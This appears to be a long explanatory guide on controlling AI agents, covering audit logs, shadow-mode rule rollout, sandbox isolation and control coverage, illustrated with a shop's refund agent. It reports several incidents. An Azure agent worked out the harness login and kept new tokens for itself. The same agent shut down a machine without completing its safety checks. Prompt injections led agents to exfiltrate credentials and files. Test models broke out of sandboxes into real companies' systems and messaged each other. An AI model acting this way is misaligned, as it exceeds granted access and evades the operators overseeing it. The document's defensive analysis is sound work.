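Another defence is to compute the hashes with a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested five kinds of tampering, 100 times each, on logs of ten records. The check detected all 500 attempts, which was expected because the simulated attacker didn't have the key. But in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) concede that an operator of their own company's system with access to both the database and the signing keys could rewrite the records and sign them again. A customer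 who had exported the records earlier could still prove that they had changed.

A hash chain can't stop an attacker who controls the machine that writes the log from adding false entries. For an internal audit, Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and storage that nobody can overwrite sufficient. They recommend publishing hashes on a blockchain only when organisations that may end up in a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral party to hold them, so the shop doesn't need a blockchain. Their full system added only about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so a million events would take up roughly half a gigabyte.

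The shop should also test the check by occasionally altering a copy of the log and confirming that it catches the change. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that one of their verifiers checked nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready.

### Introducing a rule in four phases

A badly written rule can block legitimate work on every ticket at once. Shadow mode avoids this by logging what the rule would decide about real actions while letting them all through. The idea is older than AI agents. SELinux, which restricts what programs on a Linux computer can do, has a permissive mode that logs forbidden operations without stopping them. Websites can also send browsers a report-only content security policy, which makes the browser report scripts that the policy would block but still run them.

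Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend introducing a rule in four phases. The shop could follow these phases to add a rule for its agent's replies, most of which it does not yet gate. The rule would hold any reply that promises a refund unless the log contains a matching refund.

1. **Observe.** The harness logs every reply in a standard form, without applying the rule. The shop learns how often replies mention refunds and whether its records contain the fields the rule needs.
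2. **Shadow.** The rule produces a decision on each reply, but every reply still goes out. Staff read the ones it would have held. They may find that it reacts to "we can't give refunds after 30 days", which promises nothing.
3. **Selective enforcement.** The rule blocks clear cases, such as a reply stating that the shop has refunded $80 when no refund exists. Vaguer promises go to a staff member.
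4. **Broad enforcement.** The shop extends the rule to promised discounts and replacements, once it knows how much reviewing this creates and what to do when the rule fails.

The record format should stay the same throughout so that the shop can compare phases. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues offer the sequence as practical advice but didn't test whether it works better than switching a rule on immediately.

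Similarly, PayPal starts new spending limits in shadow mode on its gateway, which serves more than 12,000 developers, so that a faulty limit can't cut off AI tools for the whole company. Sasidharan and colleagues don't report how many faulty limits shadow mode has caught.

Some agent platforms have built-in support for log-only rules, which record decisions without enforcing them. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform from Amazon's cloud business AWS, lets companies write rules for agents' tool calls, such as one that allows only refunds below $500. AWS made the rules generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Each rule can be active or log-only, according to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. In AWS's example, a refund limit stays active while a new filter for violent content only logs. The platform counts the requests on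 which a log-only rule would have changed the decision, and the owner can later activate the rule without rewriting it.

AgentCore has a second log-only setting, which applies to a whole set of rules. If the shop chose that one by mistake, it would stop enforcing its refund limit and every other rule in the set. The shop could catch the mistake by sending a forbidden test refund after each settings change.

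AWS treats a sustained count of zero changed decisions as a sign that the rule won't block current traffic. A broken rule would give the same count, so the shop should also send test replies that the rule ought to hold. If the rule holds those and holds none of 1,000 typical harmless replies, the shop can be 95% confident that the rule would wrongly hold fewer than about 0.3% of such harmless replies.

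### Comparing decisions before and after a rule change

Shadow mode tests a changed rule only as new actions come in, but the shop can test the rule on old records straight away. The result, which Mohsenzadegan and colleagues call a decision diff, lists the past requests that the new version would newly allow, send to review or refuse.

Suppose the shop limits refunds to the price of the returned item instead of the whole order, and raises the threshold for staff approval from $100 to $150. It runs both versions on 400 past requests:

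| Old decision | New decision | Requests | What staff find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Allow | 30 | Refunds between $100 and $150, as intended |
| Allow | Refuse | 12 | In nine cases, the customer had returned two items |
| Same as new | Same as old | 358 | Not examined |

The new rule is wrong for customers who return two items, and the error is easy to miss when reading the rule. The shop should fix this before anyone loses a refund. Staff should also read the newly allowed requests carefully, since nobody will review similar ones once the change takes effect.

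The comparison only works if the old records contain item prices and the agent would have made the same requests under the new rule. A real refusal might have led the agent to try something else, which old records can't show. Shadow mode has the same limitation, because the agent never receives the refusal.

Every record should show which version of the rule applied, so that staff don't judge an old refund by a rule the shop wrote later. When PayPal replaced the software that evaluates its policies, it ran the old and new versions side by side and tested that they made the same decisions.

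### Which numbers to watch

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend tracking false reviews, time in the queue, the reviewers' workload and the most common reasons for review. A false review occurs when a rule sends a harmless action to a person. If there are too many, staff may approve actions mechanically or find a way around the gate.

Suppose the shop's rule would hold 50 of 1,000 replies a week, and 45 of those are harmless. The false-review rate, which the paper defines as a share of all actions, is then 4.5%. Reviewing the 45 harmless replies at two minutes each would take staff an hour and a half. If 30 of them only mention the 30-day limit, a single exception would remove two thirds of that work.

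Shadow mode can't measure queue time because it doesn't hold any replies. The shop will learn how long customers wait only when it starts enforcing the rule, which is a good reason to begin with a few kinds of reply.

The rule's misses are among the replies it would let through, so the shop could also read a random sample of those. AWS similarly suggests checking samples with high, low and middling scores when a filter scores each request. If false promises are rare, even a few hundred replies may contain none, so the shop still needs test cases.

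### How VeriWeave Govern performed

VeriWeave Govern uses fixed rules to allow an action, refuse it or send it to a person. A prohibition overrides any permission, and an action that no rule covers goes to a person. Some actions also need evidence, such as an approved change ticket.

Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested it on 60,000 cases from fields such as healthcare and finance. It made the right decision in 98.9% of them and allowed nothing that it should have stopped. Two conventional access-control systems were right in 59% and 49% of cases.

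A program generated this benchmark's cases and correct answers, and the answers follow the same principles as VeriWeave Govern. The conventional systems didn't handle evidence or human review in this way, so they were bound to do worse. The result mainly shows that VeriWeave Govern applies its own rules correctly. Removing parts of it gives some idea of what each contributes on these cases. It wrongly allowed 28.7% of them without the evidence requirement, and 6.7% without the part that applies the policy version in force at the time.

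The researchers also wrote 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules. Two people judged them independently and agreed on every case, which suggests that the cases were fairly clear-cut. VeriWeave Govern matched their judgement on 120 cases and sent the other 30 to review, although both people would have allowed them. Those 30 are 37.5% of the 80 harmless cases. The paper gives the rate as 20% because it divides by all 150.

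The researchers' draft answers had also marked those 30 cases for review, so the software was correctly applying an overcautious policy. Shadow mode could reveal such a problem before staff have to handle the reviews. An ordinary AI model, Gemma 4 31B, matched the two people on 146 cases. Neither system allowed anything it shouldn't have, but only 70 cases called for a refusal or a review, so the true rate of wrong approvals could be as high as about 4%.

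### Using logs to sort alerts and adjust gates

At OpenAI, security software on employees' computers raises an alert when Codex does something unusual. The alert may show that a file changed, but not why. An AI triage agent then reads the Codex logs, including the user's original request, the tool calls and their results, the approval decisions and any blocked network connections. It helps the security team separate expected behaviour and harmless mistakes from cases that need attention. Deleting hundreds of files, for example, would probably be harmless if the user had asked Codex to clear a temporary folder.

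OpenAI doesn't report how often the triage agent is right. It reads tool results, so text that misled Codex could mislead the agent too. A company that copies this design should have people check some of the alerts the agent labels harmless.

OpenAI also uses the logs to see how often its network sandbox blocks Codex or prompts the user, and where its settings need adjusting. The shop could use its refund records the same way. If staff approved all of the last 200 refunds between $100 and $120, the threshold may be too low. But staff may have approved them without reviewing them, so the shop should check how many later proved wrong before it raises the threshold.

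Refused requests can show where a rule is missing. Oswal and Cadeddu's system refuses any undefined action and lists it so that an operator can decide whether to define it. The list has one row per kind of action, so an agent can't fill it by retrying the same one. Records of unused tools are also useful. PayPal's gateway identifies tools that a user keeps loading but the model never calls, and recommends removing them to save money. The shop could use the same information to remove unneeded tools from a permission profile.

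### Which rules to enforce from the first day

Shadow mode doesn't stop any actions. If the agent exports the customer list while the ban is in shadow mode, the log will show that the ban would have blocked the export, but the export will still go through. Kaptein and colleagues argue that checking actions afterwards can't satisfy regulations that require prevention. They treat such checks as a fallback for when a company can't intercept the actions, such as when an outside agent service provides only logs.

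The objection is right about some rules. Observing costs the shop whatever harm the rule would have prevented, and saves it the cost of wrong blocks. Here are illustrative figures for 1,000 actions of each type:

| | Refunds limited to the amount paid | Replies that promise refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions the rule would stop | 1 | 10 |
| Loss from each | $500 | $10 |
| Harmless actions it would stop | 4 | 200 |
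| Cost of each wrong stop | $2 | $2 |
| Total cost of only observing | $500 | $100 |
| Total cost of enforcing | $8 | $400 |

The shop should enforce the refund limit immediately but run the reply rule in observe-only mode first. It can expect many errors from an untested rule about free text, even though it can't know beforehand that this one would wrongly stop 200 replies. A rule that compares two amounts is much more predictable.

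The shop should therefore enforce its gates on exports, account deletions, refunds and address changes from the first day, along with the rule that holds a reply if the agent has read another customer's order. These rules rarely interfere with legitimate work, and most of them prevent losses that are hard to reverse. The shop can still try them on old records and test tickets before the agent goes live. Similarly, PayPal's gateway refuses a request if it can't complete the access check or a required data-protection check, even though new spending limits begin in shadow mode.

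Sometimes a rule is uncertain but the harm it is meant to prevent is irreversible. For example, the shop might want a reviewer model to take over approving account deletions. It can keep requiring staff approval and run the model in shadow mode, then compare the model's decision with the human one for each deletion. Staff shouldn't see the model's answer first, because they might copy it.

A rule in shadow mode doesn't stop harmful actions, so the shop should set a date for deciding whether to enforce, change or drop it.

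### The privacy cost of detailed logs

A log detailed enough to explain every refund may also contain customers' names, addresses, purchases and private messages. In the published settings for its own use of Codex, OpenAI logs user prompts, which may include anything an employee types. It advises other companies to redact or minimise sensitive content and keep the references and decision data that an investigator needs. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with the EU's data protection law, which limits organisations to collecting the personal data they need, but they don't establish which privacy methods would preserve enough evidence.

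Removing too much from the audit log makes the rules impossible to check. For the refund rule, the shop needs the amount, the order number and the payment system's reference for the card, but not the card number or the customer's message. To check promises in replies, the shop needs the text of the replies, which it can keep in the ticket system, putting only a reference and a hash in the audit log.

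Bindschaedler and colleagues use a similar separation. Their chain contains hashes of the detailed contents. The contents themselves are stored elsewhere, encrypted with a different key for each event, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just three keys. The separation should also let the shop delete old contents without breaking the chain. However, someone could identify a short entry, such as a phone number, by hashing every possible number and looking for a match. To prevent this, the shop should add a long random value to each entry before hashing it, and delete that value along with the contents.

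Unfamiliar actions need more caution because nobody has decided which of their details are safe to keep. Oswal and Cadeddu's table of undefined actions stores only the names of inputs, such as "recipient" or "amount", and has no column for their values.

*AuthGuard-R* recommends limiting access to the log by role and keeping only the evidence an investigation requires. The shop's support staff can work from the tickets, so only the people who investigate errors need access to the log. The shop can delete the log's detailed contents once the period for disputing a refund has passed, unless an investigation is still open.

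## Isolation and how much approval it makes unnecessary

A coding agent that works on a copy of a project, on a machine with no network connection, can run thousands of commands without approval because the worst it can do is ruin the copy. The number of approvals that isolation can replace depends on where an agent's work takes effect. It can replace most of them for a coding agent but almost none for the shop's support agent.

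### Four layers of isolation

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, part of the Codex documentation, describes the default limits on a developer's own computer. Codex can change files only in the workspace (the current project folder and some temporary folders), and its commands have no network access. The operating system enforces both limits, so they apply regardless of the model's output.

| Layer | What Codex does | What this prevents | What can still go wrong |
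|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Allows changes only in the workspace, and protects the version history and Codex's own settings there | Damage to other projects and system files | The agent can ruin unsaved work in the project |
| Processes | Applies the same limits to every program that a command starts | Avoiding the limits by starting another program | Any program can run within the limits |
| Network | Turns it off for commands | Sending data out and downloading malicious code | Web search and connectors still bring in outside text |
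| Credentials | In the cloud version, removes configured secrets before the agent starts | Theft of those secrets | The agent can find passwords that someone left in the project |

*Beyond permission prompts* (Anthropic, 2025), which introduced Claude Code's sandbox, argues that file limits and network limits only work together. Without network limits, an agent misled by injected text could read a login key and send it to an attacker. Without file limits, it could change files outside the workspace to escape the sandbox and gain network access.

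A test at Anthropic in February 2026 shows why limits matter even when an instruction comes from the user. A researcher tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer model that checks for the user's consent would have found it, since the user had entered the instruction. Blocking the connection or access to the credentials file would still have prevented the transfer.

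Credentials need their own layer because the agent often has to reach the same service that a stolen credential would give access to. Microsoft learned this with its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In an early test, the agent's access token expired. The agent could read the harness's files, so it worked out how the harness logged in, asked a researcher to complete a new login and saved the resulting tokens for itself.

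Microsoft now runs the agent's code in a small virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), separate from the harness. Programs there receive only a placeholder for each credential. When a request leaves the machine, a proxy outside checks it and swaps in a real credential that covers only that request. OpenAI similarly advises companies that host an agent's execution environment to give it a key that can only connect the environment.

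### How many questions isolation removes

The snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues makes it possible to separate the effect of the sandbox from that of the reviewer model:

| Setup | Questions for the user |
|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 10,000 |
| The user approves only actions that leave the sandbox | 720 |
| A reviewer model judges the actions that leave the sandbox | 3 |

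The sandbox removed 9,280 questions and the reviewer removed 717, leaving three, each of which followed a refusal after which the agent stopped to ask the user. The reviewer therefore cut the questions from 720 to three, a 240-fold reduction. This is close to OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for a person roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

By this count, the sandbox made 93% of approvals unnecessary, but that share depends on which control comes first. Suppose there were no sandbox and the reviewer judged all 10,000 actions, passing the same share to the user as in the snapshot. The user would get about 42 questions, and adding a sandbox would remove only 39 of them. It would also save 9,280 model reviews, or about $93 at one cent each.

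The figure of 9,280 also overstates the sandbox's benefit because few products ask about every action. Anthropic used a more realistic baseline, in which Claude Code already let the agent read files without asking. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut the remaining prompts by 84%. Anthropic doesn't say how many people this covers or how it made the comparison, and it counted prompts rather than harm. OpenAI calls its own snapshot illustrative and warns that the ratios depend on the work and the settings.

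The prompts that remain are more likely to matter. If one of every 100 prompts had concerned a dangerous connection to an outside server, it would now be one of 16. That may help people notice it, although Yan's participants did no better after a model had removed eight harmless actions from their list.

Nobody reviewed the 9,280 actions inside the sandbox, so a team should be able to tolerate anything that could happen there. OpenAI follows this principle when Codex starts. It recommends edit access for folders under version control, where people can undo changes, and read-only access for other folders.

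Isolation can also replace approval prompts that users can't evaluate. Anthropic gave Claude Code a light sandbox, with approval prompts for actions that reach outside it, because most of its users are developers who can read a shell command. Most users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, can't, so Anthropic put Cowork in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has chosen.

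### Why the refund tool still needs a gate

Even a perfect sandbox can't stop a wrong refund, because the shop's agent needs a valid credential for the payment system.

A sandbox wouldn't reduce the number of approvals the shop needs either. All four tool calls in the headphones ticket go to services outside the sandbox. Even if the shop blocked every other destination, staff would still have to approve account deletions and refunds above $100.

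Microsoft's agent took a wrong action with a valid credential it had been given, without breaking out of any isolation. Its instructions allowed it to shut down a customer's virtual machine only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent relied on a similar case in its memory, in which a shutdown had been safe, and shut down the machine.

Microsoft has since added strong isolation, but a person still has to approve every change the agent makes to production systems, and deletions are blocked. The company is working on a reviewer that would let low-risk changes through. Its experience suggests that when an agent's job is to change remote systems, isolation makes those changes easier to contain but doesn't show whether they are correct.

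Even a network limit that works as designed can let data out. Claude Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder could make the agent upload other files to those servers, into an attacker's account. The network filter checked only the destination, which was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by also checking whose account each request used. Similarly, if the shop puts its payment system on the approved list, the filter will allow any request that the payment system accepts from the agent's credential. The refund gate or the payment system therefore has to enforce the limits on the amount and the card.

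Codex relies on approval for such remote tools. According to OpenAI, it can ask for approval before calling a connector's tool that is labelled as having side effects, and always asks if the tool is labelled destructive. This depends on the tool's developer labelling it correctly. A refund tool without a label might run without approval, so the shop should gate it by name.

A company may not know in advance which remote actions need approval. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who recognises the need only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. A shop can find out more cheaply by having the agent work through old tickets on a test copy of the payment system. No money moves there, so the agent can issue refunds without approval, and staff can see which ones they would have wanted to stop.

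### Which actions a control can check

A control's coverage is the set of an agent's actions that it checks. A gate can cover only the actions that pass through it. If the shop's gate sits in front of the refund tool, it won't check a refund made by a script that connects directly to the payment system.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. They include calls to remote tools, programs started on the same machine, direct network connections and background jobs that continue after the tool call has ended. The researchers then work out which paths a control can check from different positions:

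| Position of the control | Paths it always checks, out of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway in front of remote tools | 1 | The full request to the tool |
| A gateway in front of remote and local tools | 3 | The full request to the tool |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | The tool's name, its inputs and the session |
| The core of the operating system | 13 | Files and network addresses, but not which tool the agent called |

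Controls in the operating system have the broadest coverage but get the least information about each action. They might detect a connection to the payment system, but they couldn't determine whether the refund was for the right customer. Five of the paths bypass every position except the operating system, so combining a gateway with the harness's checks wouldn't cover them.

Toyoda and colleagues tested part of this analysis with 15 fixed actions, seven of them tool calls. They compared each control's records with those of a separate sensor in the operating system. Harness checks combined with a gateway covered all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, such as writing a file or opening a direct connection. A control in the operating system covered seven of those eight actions but no tool calls. Together, they would presumably have covered 14 of the 15.

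The measurements cover only four of the 15 paths, and the rest of the table is based on the researchers' reasoning. They replayed the actions without a model, so the results don't show how often real agents take an unchecked path. They also counted an action as checked even if the control made the wrong decision about it. Still, the tests show that a control can work exactly as described and miss half of the actions.

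Microsoft had a similar experience with a real product. The mistaken shutdown went through a path that its approval policy didn't intercept, and Microsoft later found that the agent could produce a blocked effect through another channel. A control can also start too late. Anthropic received reports that Claude Code loaded a downloaded project's settings, which could run commands, before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer.

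Every refund reaches the payment system, whichever path it takes, so the shop should enforce its refund limits there. The gate in the harness is still worth having because it has access to the ticket and can return the reason for a refusal to the agent. The nightly comparison of the shop's audit records with the payment system's list also tests the gate's coverage, because any refund without a matching gate decision took a path that the gate doesn't check.

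### What missing boundaries cost in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. The tests measured hacking ability, so the models were told to attack and ran without some of the usual safeguards. That left isolation as the main protection for companies outside the tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases where the missing boundary was network isolation. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner, the test machines were connected to the internet. According to their prompt, the models had no internet access, so they mostly mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. They gained access to three organisations and, in the most serious case, to several hundred rows of production data.

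Anthropic found six such runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Even that low rate gave little protection over so many runs. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations it managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its sandboxes had no internet access of their own, but they could reach a shared, internet-connected service that supplied software packages. Agents got out through that service and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

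The test runs also weren't separated from each other. Agents that were supposed to work alone used the same service to exchange messages and share what they had discovered. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats the boundary between agents as one of five that a system needs. Sandboxing each agent doesn't create that boundary if all of them can write to the same place.

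Monitoring didn't make up for the gap. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. The agents also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account on another service. OpenAI later isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs and tightened its sandboxes.

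These incidents show how easily a company can be wrong about its own boundaries, though they are little evidence of how often an ordinary office agent would attack anyone. Krentsel and colleagues call the difference between the assumed environment and the real one the "model gap", and argue that no test before deployment can prove that this gap has been closed.

A simple test can still catch the worst errors. Before the agent starts, a script in its environment should try to reach a forbidden address and open a forbidden file, and the harness should not start the agent if either attempt succeeds. Toyoda and colleagues run a similar test before each measurement and start only once the control has blocked an action it must block. Anthropic also lists checking every route to the internet among the steps that could have prevented its incidents. Such a script wouldn't necessarily have found OpenAI's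 gap, because a direct connection would have failed as expected, so someone also has to check what each permitted service can reach.

### Whether isolation is worth the upkeep

Most useful work needs some exception to the limits. A coding agent may need network access to install a software package, for example. Codex's cloud version allows access to the network and to secrets during setup, and normally turns both off before the agent begins. For Codex on its own employees' computers, OpenAI keeps lists of permitted and blocked sites, and requires approval for any site on neither list.

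Isolation can also break the product it protects. Claude Cowork originally ran entirely inside its virtual machine, and if the machine failed to start, users couldn't do anything. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and left only code execution inside. It also moved out the connectors that run on the user's computer, because updates to the virtual machine broke them and some needed local databases. Anthropic says moving the loop weakened security only slightly, but administrators now have to decide which of those connectors to trust.

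A company's security software also can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but that doesn't replace live monitoring. Anthropic found that established isolation software held up well across its products, while a network filter it wrote itself failed. A small team should therefore use the sandbox that comes with its agent rather than build its own.

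Suppose a developer answers 50 approval prompts a day and each costs 25 cents. A sandbox that removes 84% of them saves $10.50 a day. If setting it up takes eight hours at $60 an hour, it pays for itself in about 46 working days, or about five for a team of ten.

The saving is much smaller if a reviewer model already answers the prompts. At the prices used earlier, a review costs about 1.8 cents, including the cost of wrong blocks, so the sandbox saves 76 cents a day per developer. The team of ten would need about 63 working days to recover the setup cost, and an hour of maintenance a month would use up more than a third of the saving.

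Preventing harm is then a better reason to have a sandbox than the reviews it saves. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the reviewer misses 11% of those, the 420 actions a day that no longer need review would have led to one missed harmful action about every 216 working days. If each missed action would have cost $10,000, a sandbox that contained them all would save the team about $46 a day. The sandbox won't contain all of them, since some harm happens inside the workspace, but even a quarter of that amount would exceed the saving in reviews.

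The shop's agent runs no code, so a sandbox would save no approvals, and a full virtual machine would add work for little benefit. The shop can get most of the protection by restricting the agent's server to the few services the eight tools use and keeping the payment credential where the model can't read it. If the shop later adds a tool that opens customers' attachments or runs scripts, that tool should run in a sandbox without network access from the start.

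## In what order to add controls, and when to give an agent more freedom

The shop has only one developer, so it can't build gates, audit records and isolation all at once, and people disagree about which to build first. Permission profiles can wait until the agent has more than one kind of task.

### Three opinions about the order

Starting with gates makes sense if someone can name the few actions that would do the most harm, and if every route to those actions passes through a gate. Both conditions hold for the shop. It chose the agent's eight tools, and every refund reaches the payment system however the agent requests it. A rule that compares a refund with the amount paid is also quick to write. But a coding agent can delete a file or open a connection in many ways that bypass a gate on tool calls.

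There is strong evidence that both people and reviewer models misjudge actions. The case for isolation is that a blocked connection stays blocked even if they wrongly approve an action. In OpenAI's snapshot, the sandbox also removed 93% of approval requests. But isolation can't stop an agent from issuing a wrong refund, and teams can be wrong about the limits they have set, as the incidents of July 2026 showed.

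People who would start with audit records argue that nobody knows what a new agent will do, so early rules are guesses. A survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers from October 2026 gives this some support. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI systems that help run online services, also recommends starting with reliable evidence. It cites RCACopilot, a tool for diagnosing cloud failures, whose developers deployed data collection before adding a language model.

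However, the shop already knows that refunds move money, even if it can't predict how often its agent will request them. Starting with records alone is reasonable only if the team can accept whatever the agent does while people are watching.

The right order therefore depends on the deployment:

| Deployment | Build first | Minimum of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a few tools that change remote records, such as the shop's | Gates | Log every tool call; limit the network and keep credentials away from the model |
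| Coding agent that runs shell commands | Isolation | Gate pushes and deployments; log commands |
| Agent that only reads and drafts | Audit records | Limit which records it can open; give it no tool for sending |
| Agent that is already running without controls | A gate or network limit around the most sensitive data | Start a log the same day |

The first stage should always include some of each of the three, because the simplest version of each takes little work to add. The team also needs a way to stop the agent and cancel its credentials.

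Advisers also disagree about what to do first when a company already has many agents running. OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs starts with an inventory of every agent, its owner and everything it can reach. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the security company Illumio, told Help Net Security that a complete inventory can wait. He would pick the agent that can access data the company must not lose, write down the three or four things it needs to do, and limit it to those. His order is better if the inventory would take months, since the most dangerous agent would stay unrestricted until it was finished. But the company still needs the inventory, because the agent it worries about most may not be the one with the most access.

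### Whether the later stages ever come

Any plan that adds controls in stages could stall after the first stage. Nandakumara says organisations intend to lock an agent down once they understand it better, but "that day rarely comes". Nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful.

Some evidence on how common the controls are comes from Hu (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, which examined 70 publicly available agent projects:

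| Isolation | Share of projects | Audit records | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | None | 40% |
| Separate process, with partial protection | 45% | Basic text logs | 35% |
| Container, with its own file and network limits | 31% | Structured records | 20% |
| WebAssembly sandbox, with finer limits | 7% | Tamper-evident records | 5% |

62% of the projects had at most a separate process, and 75% had at most basic logs. Hu finalized the list of projects on 23 March 2026. AI agents helped search the code, and people checked their findings. When people reviewed 15 of the projects again, they initially agreed with 94% of the entries.

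These figures describe software rather than the companies that use it. A small teaching project counts as much as a widely used product, and a company may add its own logs to a harness that has none. The figures also come from a single point in time, so they can't show whether a missing control will be added later.

One of Hu's results suggests that projects tend to adopt controls together. All the projects with container isolation also had a policy engine (software that applies written rules to the agent's actions), compared with 23% of the others. But the paper also reports that 89% of projects combined strong isolation with structured safety controls, which is impossible if strong isolation means container isolation, since only 31% had that. Even if the association is real, it may only mean that larger projects have more controls of every kind.

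The survey results are more worrying. Of the respondents, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, and 70% now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. Only a quarter named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least-chosen option. Three in four had experienced at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year.

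Help Net Security doesn't name the survey's sponsor. It quotes only Nandakumara, whose employer sells software that restricts connections between systems and so benefits when companies worry about missing boundaries. The survey doesn't show how many of the 62% added the safeguards later.

The danger is therefore plausible, but neither source proves it. An easy precaution is to make each new control a condition for something people want. OpenAI recommends an "expansion gate", where before an agent gets more reach, the team documents how it could fail, what could influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. If the shop's staff want the agent to issue refunds, they have to finish the nightly comparison with the payment system first, and that condition is harder to ignore than a date in the calendar.

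### How Anthropic introduced auto mode

Anthropic widened the use of auto mode in stages over about seven months:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Research preview on the Team plan |
| 10 July | Available to all Claude Code users |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| 21 October | On by default in Claude Science, wherever auto mode is available |
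| Week after 22 October | Planned default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

The first two dates come from Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* adds that an administrator had to approve the preview before a team could use it. At first, the reviewer trusted only the working folder and the code repositories configured for it, and treated a company's other systems as external until an administrator listed them. Anthropic still recommended using isolated environments at that stage.

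Hall (2026) reported the August change in *PSA* on the day it took effect. According to Anthropic's release notes, people who had set their own default kept it unless they accepted a one-time offer to switch, and defaults managed by an organisation didn't change.

In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional on the Enterprise plan and for customers who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider, to give administrators time to review the change. It planned to make auto mode the default for these customers within about a month. According to the current manual, from Claude Code version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode regardless of plan. For the other Claude apps, Anthropic said in October that it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their default. Administrators can choose a different default or turn auto mode off.

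Anthropic sensibly started with a limited group, strengthened the reviewer after outside tests, and let users switch back. But in its March announcement, it didn't say what results would justify making auto mode the default. In August, it said auto mode should be at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Outsiders can't tell whether it chose that standard before it saw the results. Anthropic didn't say in either announcement what would make it reverse the change.

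The move to other apps also goes beyond the published evidence. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but notes that the data in the August announcement are specific to Claude Code. An agent that sends emails or edits a shared calendar can cause different harm from one that edits code, so those results may not carry over.

#### What customers report

Anthropic reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. It also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. Customers who chose auto mode may already have been more productive, and neither figure measures harm.

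*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three customers in more detail. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, the engineer Kai Zhou had already built a similar gate. It sent each action to a small model, which approved about 90% and passed sensitive ones to a person. He now uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once. One agent ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests.

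All three companies combine auto mode with other controls, and their engineers still keep some work for themselves:

| Company | Other controls | What engineers don't leave to auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Nuro | Fixed rules against the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes | Zhou checks reviews of colleagues' code before they go out |
| Gusto, which makes business software | A proxy that checks calls to connected tools and limits permissions | One engineer checks each tool call by hand when working on production systems |
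| Garner Health, a healthcare technology company | Standard workflows and records of what agents do | One manager blocks messages to other people |

Garner Health had given Claude Code to all 550 of its employees. Evan Magnussen, the manager there, says it would be very dangerous to let all of them build their own workflows without such records.

These accounts are weak evidence that auto mode is safe, because Anthropic chose the customers and published their stories, and none includes a count of the harmful actions that got through. They are better evidence of how experienced users divide work between themselves and the agent. People who like auto mode still take back control of production changes and messages to others, which are high-impact actions under the shop's tests.

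### Choosing which action to free first

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only advise people, and six investigate problems but can't change anything. Only two can act on the systems they manage, both within narrow limits, and no one has run a controlled comparison of outcomes in production for either. Researchers have therefore published little direct evidence about what happens when such agents get more authority.

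Zhao and colleagues recommend that the first action an agent takes alone should be frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. Frequent actions produce evidence quickly, and mistakes in reversible actions can be undone while the evidence comes in. Zhao and colleagues point to Narya, an older system without a language model, which chooses from a fixed set of repairs. Its developers ran nine experiments in production.

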